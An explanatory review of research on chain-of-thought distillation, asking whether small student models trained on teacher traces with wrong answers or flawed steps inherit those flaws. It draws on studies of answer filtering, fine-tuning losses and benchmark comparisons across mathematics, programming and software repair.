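# Do small models trained on flawed chain-of-thought reasoning inherit the flaws?

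## What is a flawed trace, and what would it mean for the flaw to transfer?

Chain-of-thought distillation trains a small language model to solve problems step by step. A large model, the teacher, writes out its reasoning for a set of questions, and a small model, the student, trains on those texts until it writes similar ones. The reasoning before the answer is called the trace, a chain of thought or a rationale. Writing it out makes a large difference to small models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model of 6 billion parameters on GSM8K, their collection of grade-school word problems. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when it had learned to give only the answer.

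Teacher models make mistakes, and some of them end up in the training texts. The student model might learn these mistakes along with everything else. That worry is imprecise, because a trace can go wrong in more than one way and "learning the mistake" can mean at least four things.

### One equation, several traces

In a correct trace for the equation 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1, multiplying out the bracket gives 5 − 2x + 6 = 1, which simplifies to 11 − 2x = 1 and then to x = 5.

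Now suppose the teacher gets a sign wrong and writes 5 − 2x − 6 = 1. If it continues from there, it gets −1 − 2x = 1 and then x = −1. This is a propagated error, meaning that later steps use the wrong result. The whole text is a wrong-answer trace, but only one step is bad, because the algebra after it follows correctly from the line with the wrong sign. Real wrong-answer traces are often like this. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) used language models to grade the steps of failed attempts, and they rated most of the intermediate reasoning as correct. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) provides an extreme case. It prompts a model to play a confident seventh-grade student and reason its way to a given wrong answer. On one problem, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the correct result, 10, and then added a step to force the required wrong answer, 4.

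The teacher can also write the same wrong line, 5 − 2x − 6 = 1, but continue with 11 − 2x = 1 as if the sign had been right, and finish at x = 5. This is a local error, because no later step builds on it. The trace is a false positive, a term Cobbe and colleagues used in 2021 for solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) uses a slightly broader definition that includes incomplete reasoning.

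Whether an error is systematic is a separate question, and answering it takes many traces. Suppose a teacher keeps the minus sign inside a bracket whenever a negative number multiplies the bracket. It expands 7 − 3(x − 2) = 4 to 7 − 3x − 6 = 4 and gets x = −1, when the answer is 3. It solves 5 + 2(x − 3) = 1 correctly because the multiplier is positive. Errors without such a trigger are scattered. If we had only the trace containing 7 − 3x − 6 = 4, we couldn't tell whether the teacher slipped once or would make the same error every time. Sorting errors by type is difficult for a similar reason. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) classes sign flips and dropped terms as calculation errors and misapplied rules as reasoning errors. The wrong line above could belong to either group, depending on what produced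 it.

### What fine-tuning does with a wrong sign

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol), and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, adjusts the model so that the tokens of some example texts become more probable. For a question q and an example text with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to the last, the standard loss, which Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, write out for trace distillation, is

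loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with an average taken over all the examples. Training lowers this number. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a token is true, so the loss rewards the student for imitating a wrong token exactly as it does for a right one.

Suppose the student has just written "5 − 2x" and gives a plus sign probability 0.9 and a minus sign 0.1. The loss at this token is −log 0.9, about 0.11, on the correct trace and −log 0.1, about 2.30, on the flawed one. Training pushes up the target token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the flawed trace pushes the student towards the minus sign about nine times as hard as the correct trace pushes it towards the plus sign. A wrong token therefore affects a student that already knows some algebra more than a right one does, at least at first. But the flawed trace also contains many other tokens, and most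 of them are correct.

With ideal training, the student's probabilities would match the frequencies in the data. If one trace in ten has the wrong sign when a negative number comes before a bracket, and the question gives no clue as to which, the ideal student writes the wrong sign there with probability 0.1. The error never appears under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, but it appears one time in ten under sampling, which draws tokens in proportion to their probability. A systematic error can be predicted from the question. If the teacher gets the sign wrong every time a negative number comes before a bracket, the error's frequency there is 1 and both decoding methods reproduce it. Real students are finite and their training stops early, so this is only a baseline for what imitation would do.

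The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's traces. In other versions, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token, so the teacher's flaws can reach the student through the grades even when the teacher writes no trace.

### Why training sets keep only right answers

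The usual defence against flawed traces goes back to two methods from 2022. The first is STaR, or "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which trains a model on traces it wrote itself. The researchers gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and had it write a trace and an answer for every training question. They discarded the traces with wrong answers, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and used the improved model to write new traces, repeating the process until progress stopped. When the model got a question wrong, it tried again with the correct answer as a hint, and successful traces from that attempt were added to the training set without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone.

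Zelikman and colleagues stated the assumption behind this filtering, that traces leading to correct answers are better than traces that do not. They also recognized that it is weaker when answers are easy to guess. In long addition, wrong working almost always produces a wrong sum, so the filter catches it. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a model that guesses will be right a fifth of the time whatever it writes beforehand. When they sampled more randomly to collect more usable traces, the extra traces included more correct answers reached through bad reasoning. In arithmetic, the students' working became meaningless and learning stalled. This is an early sign that such false positives can do harm, though they report it as an observation from development, not a controlled comparison.

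*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) used the same filter with a separate teacher and student. Its method, Fine-tune-CoT, prompts a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to think step by step, keeps the traces with correct answers, and fine-tunes students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters to predict the next token of those traces. On MultiArith, a set of short arithmetic word problems, the largest student's accuracy was 5% when it was only prompted to reason, 33% after fine-tuning, and 53% after fine-tuning on up to 64 different traces per problem.

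Ho and colleagues also checked by hand the traces that passed the filter. On Date Understanding, a multiple-choice task about calendar dates, 28% of the traces with right answers contained faulty reasoning. Removing those traces did not obviously help. The 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 60.4% after training on all 170 filtered traces and 55.0% after training on only the 123 without faulty reasoning. Those 123 did better than the same number chosen at random from the filtered traces, which gave a score of 50.5%. But the test had only 111 questions, so that 4.5-point gap is a difference of five questions. The smallest student scored no better than chance with any of the three sets.

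Results like these gave researchers little reason to pay for stricter checking, which is expensive. Comparing a final answer with the known one takes a line of code, but judging steps took human annotators. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) collected step labels for GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems cut about a fifth of their data and left 1,560 labelled solutions. Answer filtering, which many papers call rejection sampling, became the default. Yu and colleagues still describe it as standard in 2026, though the same paper reports that training on wrong-answer traces works nearly as well as training on right-answer ones.

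### Rewarding the final answer

Reinforcement learning doesn't use example traces. The student writes its own attempts at a question, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the reward often depends only on the final answer. Amjith and colleagues, for example, use a reward of 1 for an exactly correct final answer and −1 for anything else.

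*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), filtering and reinforcement learning with one formula. In each method, training changes the probability of every token in a text, and a coefficient sets the direction of the change and scales its size. Under SFT the coefficient is always 1, which makes the text more likely. Answer filtering sets it to 1 for texts with a right answer and in effect to 0 for the others. The paper's own reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores several attempts at the same question and gives those below the group's average a negative coefficient, which makes them less likely. The table shows the coefficients for the traces for 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1. The last column assumes that the student wrote all three traces as one group, with a reward of 1 or 0 for each, and shows each reward minus the average, before GRPO rescales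 it.

| Trace | Final answer | SFT on everything | SFT after answer filtering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | x = 5 | 1 | 1 | +1/3 |
| Propagated sign error | x = −1 | 1 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Local sign error (false positive) | x = 5 | 1 | 1 | +1/3 |

No column in the table distinguishes the false positive from the correct trace. Local errors, by definition, do not change the final answer, so filtering and final-answer rewards do not catch them.

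### Four meanings of transfer

Researchers who ask whether flaws transfer have measured at least four things: lower answer accuracy, repetition of the same mistake, a higher rate of incorrect reasoning steps, and changed behaviour on other tasks. A study can find any one of these without the others.

Answer accuracy is the most common measure of transfer and the easiest to collect. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, inserted six types of error into GSM8K solutions, modelled on mistakes that their own student had made, and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, on the corrupted solutions. Some versions of the data corrupted the trace, some the answer, and some both. Averaged over these versions, the share of test problems that the student solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8%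 when every example was corrupt. Reinforcement learning on the original problems, with a reward for the final answer, then raised accuracy to about 60%, the same level that a clean start reached. The drop after supervised fine-tuning does not, on its own, show whether the student learned to make the six inserted errors or simply became worse at arithmetic.

To tell these students apart, a researcher has to look for the particular mistake. For the sign error, the researcher gives the student new equations in which a negative number multiplies a bracket, counts the wrong signs, and does the same for a student trained on clean traces. The second count is needed because small models get signs and sums wrong even without learning from flawed traces. Ho and colleagues found that calculation slips made up a large part of their students' errors on arithmetic tasks. A student can also copy the error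 every time and lose little accuracy. If one test problem in twenty contains such a bracket, the error lowers its score by at most five percentage points.

The step error rate is the share of judged steps in a student's traces that are factually or logically wrong, whether or not the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues measured something similar, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step, and found that two models differed more on this measure than on answer accuracy. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on its own right-answer traces, as in STaR, got 23.5% of GSM8K answers wrong, and the same model after SFT on human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But 19.8% of the first model's right-answer solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The annotators disagreed often enough that the plausible ranges for these two rates overlap,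 so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size.

A student model can write bad steps even when its training traces contain none. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained 124-million-parameter models only on valid traces, using synthetic word problems for which a program can check every step. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers still came with an invalid trace. To show that a student inherited bad steps from flawed traces, a study therefore needs to compare it with a student trained on clean ones.

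Changed behaviour on other tasks is the loosest of the four meanings. A student trained on flawed algebra might write worse code or reason differently about science, even when the task involves no negative brackets, and its performance could improve or decline. Yu and colleagues tested their mathematics students on programming and science questions for this reason. Tests limited to equations would miss such a change. A researcher who finds one still has to work out whether the errors caused it or whether any further training on algebra would have had the same effect.

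## Do students trained only on wrong-answer traces still improve?

In mathematics, students trained only on wrong-answer traces improve nearly as much as those trained on right-answer traces. Yu and colleagues ran the broadest test, splitting one teacher's traces by whether the final answer was correct and training separate students on the two groups. Results were similar in experiments on competitive programming and on building large training sets, but in one experiment on software repair, wrong answers did harm. In most of these comparisons, filtering out wrong answers also removes hard problems and long traces, so a change in the student's score may have little to do with the errors.

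### One teacher's traces, split by answer

Yu and colleagues drew 3,000 problems at random from DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 traces for each problem in its non-thinking mode, which produces worked solutions with little trial and error. A program compared the 48,000 final answers with the known ones and marked 22,222 traces correct and 25,778 incorrect. The researchers trained four students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on one group or the other, then sampled 16 responses to every problem in five math benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses and the share of the gain, calculated from those averages.

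| Student | Loss | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong-answer traces | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −log p | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −p | 6.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | −log p | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | −p | 19.1 | 44.1 | 42.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −log p | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −p | 20.1 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 95% |
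| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −log p | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −p | 17.5 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 95% |

Yu and colleagues report that, overall, students trained on wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces and kept 94.7% of the gain over the untrained model. The share of the gain is more informative, because even a student that learned nothing could have a large share of the accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 60% of the score it later reached with correct traces. It is also the exception in the table, since it kept only 79% of the gain under the standard loss.

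The standard loss is −log p, where p is the probability the student assigns to the target token. In the earlier algebra example, it pushes the student nine times as hard toward the unlikely minus sign as toward the likely plus sign. The alternative loss, −p, pushes in proportion to p(1 − p), so it pushes equally hard toward both signs. If surprising wrong tokens caused much of the harm, −p should narrow the gap between the two groups of students. It narrows the average gap only slightly, from 1.0 percentage point with the standard loss to 0.8.

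Changing the teacher made little difference either. With Gemma3-12B-it as the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% after training on correct traces and 38.4% after training on wrong ones. The gap was wider with the much longer traces that Qwen3-4B writes in its thinking mode, where the student scored 46.5% after correct traces and 44.4% after wrong ones.

The students also improved outside mathematics. Yu and colleagues tested them on MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Training with the standard loss raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on the three from 27.4% to 37.3% with correct traces and to 38.9% with wrong ones. Across all the students, those trained on correct traces and those trained on wrong ones typically differed by about a point.

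Some of this improvement probably comes from learning to finish and state an answer, rather than from better reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 14.4% before training, 21.3% after training on correct traces, and 23.0% after training on wrong ones. A score as low as 14.4% probably means the model often failed to give a readable answer, and wrong-answer traces show how to give one as well as correct traces do.

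The mathematics results suggest something similar. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved an average of 50.5% of the problems at least once. Training with the standard loss raised this to 57.5% with correct traces and 56.1% with wrong ones, which are much smaller gains than the 19 or 20 points in the table. So training mainly made the student reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

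### What the students learned

Yu and colleagues call their explanation for their results the behavioural hypothesis. They propose that a student imitating long traces mainly learns to break a problem into parts, link the steps and keep going, and that it supplies most of the facts from what it already knows, so errors in the trace do little harm. Li and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that flawed traces can be useful.

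Students trained on science questions and tested on mathematics provide good evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 27.2% in mathematics after training on correct science traces and 26.8% after training on wrong ones. With mathematics traces and the standard loss, it scored 26.5% after correct traces and 25.9% after wrong ones. It can hardly have learned the facts it needed for competition mathematics from science questions.

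Yu and colleagues also trained two larger students on problems that each could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. The researchers sampled many traces per problem to make these sets as large as the usual one, and the students gained about as much as they did from 3,000 random problems. Using fewer problems generally did no harm. After answer filtering, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 28.0% with traces from 500 problems (128 attempts each) and 26.8% with traces from 16,000 problems (four attempts each).

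A student can copy a way of reasoning very closely. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts how often a model backtracks, or stops to reconsider an earlier step. Before training, Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace, at a rate of 11.9 times per thousand tokens. It then trained on 40,000 chemistry traces from the larger model Kimi K3, which backtracked only 0.23 times per thousand tokens, and its own rate fell to 0.27. The student had absorbed a habit of checking less. This supports the part of the behavioural hypothesis about what students absorb, but it doesn't show whether the absorbed style is what raises accuracy.

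If students memorised the answers in their training data, those trained on wrong answers should do badly on the training problems. Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base, which initially scored 13.1% on those problems. With the standard loss, it scored 34.6% after training on wrong-answer traces and 36.4% after training on correct ones. With the −p loss, the scores were 34.1% and 35.4% respectively. The student therefore did not simply memorise the wrong answers.

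But the test counted correct answers and did not check whether the student repeated particular wrong ones. The student was still wrong about two times in three, and some of those wrong answers may have been the teacher's. Memorising the teacher's answers would also have been difficult, because one problem could have as many as 16 wrong-answer traces, which need not agree. A teacher that always made the same mistake would be a harder test.

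Wrong-answer traces also helped when correct ones were scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces alone, and 26.4% when Yu and colleagues added five wrong-answer traces for every correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew from 512 towards 5,120. The student went through each dataset 15 times, so it trained for six times as many steps on the mixture of 3,072 traces as on the 512 correct ones. The result is useful to someone who has run out of correct traces, but it doesn't show that wrong traces are as good as additional correct ones would have been.

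The wrong traces in these experiments were also mostly good. The teacher was competent, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of its failures were nearly correct. In one example, the problem is to multiply 8/4 · 12/8 · 16/12 · … · 2008/2004. Each factor has the form (n + 1)/n, with n running from 1 to 501, so nearly everything cancels and leaves 502. The wrong-answer trace uses the same pattern and cancellation but runs n from 2 to 502, which gives 503/2. This is a propagated error, since the later steps use the wrong range, but a student that imitates the trace still sees the right method. The results provide little evidence about traces in which the method itself is wrong.

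### Filtering also removes hard problems

In competitive programming, training on wrong-answer traces has even worked better than training on correct ones. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write solutions to problems from the CodeContests collection, then tested the programs. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the solutions that passed, on an equal number that failed every test, or on all the solutions.

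| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failed every test | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |

For comparison, DeepSeek's own distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored 51.3% on LiveCodeBench, a point less than the student trained only on failures.

Ahmad and colleagues investigated this surprising result and found that the failed solutions came from harder problems, so their comparison varied both correctness and difficulty. Wrong programs might well be worse training material than right ones, with the harder problems more than making up for it. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to pair a passing and a failing solution to the same problem. The advantage of training on failed solutions also shrinks to 0.2 points on CodeContests.

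The experiment by Yu and colleagues has a milder version of the same flaw. Problems the teacher solved in all 16 attempts appear only among the correct traces, and problems it never solved appear only among the wrong ones. The wrong-answer set was also 16% larger. Yu and colleagues found that easy problems work about as well as random ones, which suggests that difficulty mattered little in their case, but they tested this on larger students.

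Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, compared filters at equal dataset sizes. For each domain, they collected 63,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a random 31,600 of the answers that passed. For mathematics questions, training on randomly selected answers gave an average of 64.8% on three mathematics benchmarks. Training on answers that passed a GPT model's correctness check gave 61.4%, a drop of more than twice its standard error. Using all 63,200 answers gave 65.6%. On science benchmarks, the checked answers did slightly better than the random ones, 48.3% against 46.7%.

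In programming and science, other filters scored highest, but none clearly beat keeping everything. Guha and colleagues therefore dropped answer filtering, which they had used in an earlier version of their dataset. The final version has 1.2 million examples, and the 7-billion-parameter student trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition. These experiments measure the effect of leaving wrong answers in a mixture, so they are a weaker test than training on wrong answers alone. The checker was another language model, which can misjudge answers, particularly on hard problems.

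In the same project, Guha and colleagues selected harder questions, using estimated difficulty for programming and the length of a model's response for mathematics, and scores rose several points above those from random questions. Filtering out wrong answers tends to remove such questions. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers questions with images, found that filtering by difficulty and by length both lowered performance, and attributed this to a loss of variety in the answers. Which questions are kept and how varied the remaining answers are may therefore both matter, apart from whether the answers are right.

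Answer filtering is also limited because it can only keep problems that the teacher solves. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a study of mathematical proofs, the 768 correct traces covered every problem that the teacher could solve unaided. A student trained on them scored 6 or higher in 29 attempts, against 20 for the baseline, all on the same five problems. Another student, trained on traces with hints inserted to help the teacher past its failures, reached that score in 41 attempts, on six problems.

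Problems that a model never solves, which a filter for correct answers would discard, can still be useful for training. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) examines a form of on-policy distillation in which one copy of a model sees a worked solution and teaches another copy that does not. The model had failed every training question in all 12 attempts. After about 16 passes through these questions, the share that the student solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 25 to 48 percentage points when it answered without a thinking section, and by 12 or 13 points when it used one. These gains were measured on the training questions themselves. Because the teacher had correct solutions, they also don't show that wrong traces alone would be enough.

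### A thousand traces against 421

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a larger advantage for unfiltered data. Their method trains a reasoning model to write less when a problem is easy. They collected 1,000 traces, of which 421 had correct answers. The model trained on all 1,000 scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition with 30 problems. The model trained only on the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3% and 33.3%. They conclude that models learn how to reason from traces with wrong answers.

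The evidence for this is thin. Out of 30 problems, the scores were 15 correct against 13 on AIME and 16 against 10 on HMMT. If each problem is an independent trial, the standard error of the 20-point gap on HMMT is about 12.5 points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

The paper's main results give more reason to doubt the gap. Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the only model in the paper whose untuned scores resemble those in the filtering comparison. In the main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the full method, which uses unfiltered data, gives that model 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. This HMMT score is about 20 points lower than the one for unfiltered data in the filtering comparison, and almost the same as the score for the correct traces alone.

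The unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, so part of any real advantage could come from the extra examples. Fan and colleagues point to another cause, which is that the filter removed long exploratory traces on hard problems. On AIME, training on either set lowered accuracy from the untuned model's 73.3%, though the unfiltered set lowered it less.

### Answers that only look wrong

A trace can fail an answer check without containing a mistake. It may reach a length limit before stating an answer, or state the answer in a form the checker cannot read. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes on-policy distillation with students of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters that often failed to finish. From one starting point in the study, the unfinished responses rarely marked a final answer, but the correct value often appeared early in the text. An answer filter would reject these responses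 as wrong. It is unsurprising that students learn from a set of wrong-answer traces if it contains many like these.

The size of this effect differs between studies. Ahmad and colleagues kept only responses with a complete reasoning section and a program that could be parsed, so cut-off traces cannot explain why their failed solutions worked so well as training data. Length limits did affect the data of Fan and colleagues. They report a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens for the lengths of the unfiltered traces, but their training allowed at most 32,768 tokens per example. Lengths between 0 and 32,768 can have a standard deviation of at most 16,384, so some traces must have exceeded the limit, and the student cannot have trained on those in full. A count of the cut-off and misread answers among the 25,778 wrong traces of Yu and colleagues would help show how much of their result depends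 on real errors.

Some problems labelled "unsolved" are ones that the model solves rarely, so the label depends on the number of attempts. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, the untrained model made eight new attempts at each question it had failed 12 times out of 12. It solved between 7% and 24% of these questions at least once, depending on the setting.

### Software repair, where wrong answers did harm

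Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Co-PatcheR*, reached the opposite conclusion about filtering. They trained models of 14 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software projects, using traces mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One model finds the faulty files and lines and writes a patch, and two others write tests that reproduce the bug. For finding faults, they compared a student trained on filtered traces with one trained on the same number of unfiltered traces, a mix of right and wrong ones. The student trained on filtered traces was clearly more accurate at identifying the faulty files and lines. Filtering also improved patch writing and testing.

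Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the student already knows. A language model sees a lot of general mathematics in pretraining, so it mainly needs to learn from the traces how to structure its reasoning, and it can tolerate some wrong answers in them. Software repair is much rarer in pretraining, so a small model also has to learn the content of the task from the traces. This explanation fits the behavioural hypothesis, which assumes that the student can supply the facts itself. The explanation remains a conjecture because they did not vary how familiar the task was.

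There are other possible reasons. Their full filter removed very long traces as well as wrong answers, so the apparent effect of removing wrong answers may come from removing long traces. Long reasoning also helped little in this task. Raising the reasoning limit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens increased its success rate only from 43.8% to 44.2%. Removing long traces therefore probably did not hurt the student here, though it may in competition mathematics. The errors may also differ. A mathematics trace with one wrong index still demonstrates a sound method, whereas a repair trace that focuses on the wrong file early may contain little sound reasoning after that.

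The project also produced harmful traces that no answer filter would catch. Tang and colleagues gave the teacher the correct patch and asked it to write reasoning leading to it without mentioning the patch. When the teacher lacked necessary context, it invented details, such as functions that were not in the code it was given. After training on these traces, the student failed ten issues it had previously solved, six of them because it used made-up names.

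Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, report similar damage from traces written towards a known answer. By varying the prompt, they showed that the instruction to justify the answer caused more of the harm than the answer's presence did. They recommend that teachers write their traces without seeing the answer, because a correctness check cannot detect the problem.

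## Why can a wrong trace teach nearly as well as a right one?

There are three main explanations. The first is that most steps in a wrong-answer trace are sound, so the student still trains on plenty of good reasoning. The second is that text from a language model resembles what the student would write itself, which may make it easier to learn from, whether it is right or wrong. The third is that wrong-answer traces may be more varied, which would reduce overfitting, where a student fits its training texts so closely that it does worse on anything else.

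All three could be true at once, but they predict different results. If the benefit comes from sound steps, accuracy should fall as the steps get worse. If closeness is enough, even badly flawed traces should work, as long as a similar model wrote them. If the benefit comes from less overfitting, it should appear mainly on unfamiliar tasks.

### Human solutions against model traces

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on human solutions, on model traces with right answers, or on model traces with wrong answers. For most tasks, the teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 traces for each problem, and the researchers randomly picked one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where both existed.

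The tests were GSM8K, MATH500 (500 competition problems), MBPP (short Python programming tasks) and Countdown. In Countdown, the model combines three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The Countdown dataset has no human solutions. The table shows the highest percentage of problems that each student solved at any point in training, using greedy decoding.

| Task | Student | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
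|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
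| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on wrong-answer traces beat training on human solutions, except for Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematics. That model already scored 69% on GSM8K and 53% on MATH500 without training. But training on human solutions was a weak baseline. On MATH500, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 17% and 19% after it, the same as they scored without training when the prompt contained four worked examples.

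Reporting the best score also overstates how well some of the students did. Averaged over all of training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 15% on MATH500 with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human solutions, the reverse of their ranking by best score. The result for Gemma-2-2B is more reliable. Over five runs, its mean best score was 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 22.3% with right-answer traces, and the scores varied by less than a point between runs.

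On GSM8K, two students did slightly better when trained on wrong-answer traces than on right-answer ones. The teacher rarely failed these problems, so Chandra and colleagues had only 594 wrong-answer traces, which they compared with 594 right-answer traces drawn at random from a much larger set. The wrong-answer traces probably covered harder problems, as in the programming experiment by Ahmad and colleagues.

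The advantage of right answers was clearest on Countdown, where they roughly doubled the students' scores. Training on wrong-answer traces still raised scores above those of the three untrained students, which scored 6%, 16% and 9% with four worked examples in the prompt.

The Countdown task may explain the large gap. To make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, a model has to try combinations until one works, such as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. In one wrong-answer trace, the teacher noticed that 63 − 6 = 57, found no way to make the 6, and finished with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. A student can learn the arithmetic and the answer format from this trace, but the trace also shows the teacher giving up on the target. Most of the skill in Countdown is checking whether an attempt has worked, which the teacher always fails to do in a wrong-answer trace.

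### How much of a wrong trace is sound?

Chandra and colleagues inspected ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces by hand from each of two teachers. Six of Gemma-2-27B-IT's wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, and four were wrong throughout. Six of its right-answer traces were fully correct, and four had faulty reasoning. The other teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Seven of its wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, and two of its right-answer traces were faulty.

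In one problem from the inspection, the wrong-answer trace teaches counting better than the right-answer trace. The task is to count the ways a student can choose four courses out of six, if the choice must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses, algebra and geometry. The answer is 9. In the wrong-answer trace, the teacher correctly divides the choices into those with both mathematics courses, only algebra and only geometry. It then miscounts the ways to pick two courses from the remaining three as 6 instead of 3, and gets 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. In the right-answer trace, it counts the choices with both mathematics courses three times, and 3 + 3 + 3 happens to equal 9.

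If examples like this are common, answer filtering separates good reasoning from bad less well than it appears to, and models should learn about equally well from either set. The samples are too small to establish that such examples are common, since four faulty traces out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%.

A stronger test is to make the reasoning worse on purpose. Chandra and colleagues told the teacher to solve the MATH training problems with invented formulas and incorrect reasoning at every step. One problem says that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons, which is 3. In the flawed trace, the teacher multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26. The researchers mixed traces like this with right-answer traces in different proportions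 and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures. The table shows the model's best accuracy on MATH500 and its loss at the start of training.

| Training texts | Accuracy (%) | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17 | 0.86 |
| Right-answer traces | 23 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary wrong-answer traces | 19 | 0.58 |
| 25% wholly flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
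| 100% wholly flawed | 8 | 0.59 |

Accuracy falls with each increase in the share of wholly flawed traces. A shortage of good traces cannot be the whole cause, because training only on wholly flawed traces left the model below the 12% it scored untrained and without worked examples. Ordinary wrong-answer traces lowered accuracy about as much as replacing somewhat less than a quarter of the right-answer traces with wholly flawed ones. This is good evidence that much of what the model learns from wrong-answer traces comes from their sound steps.

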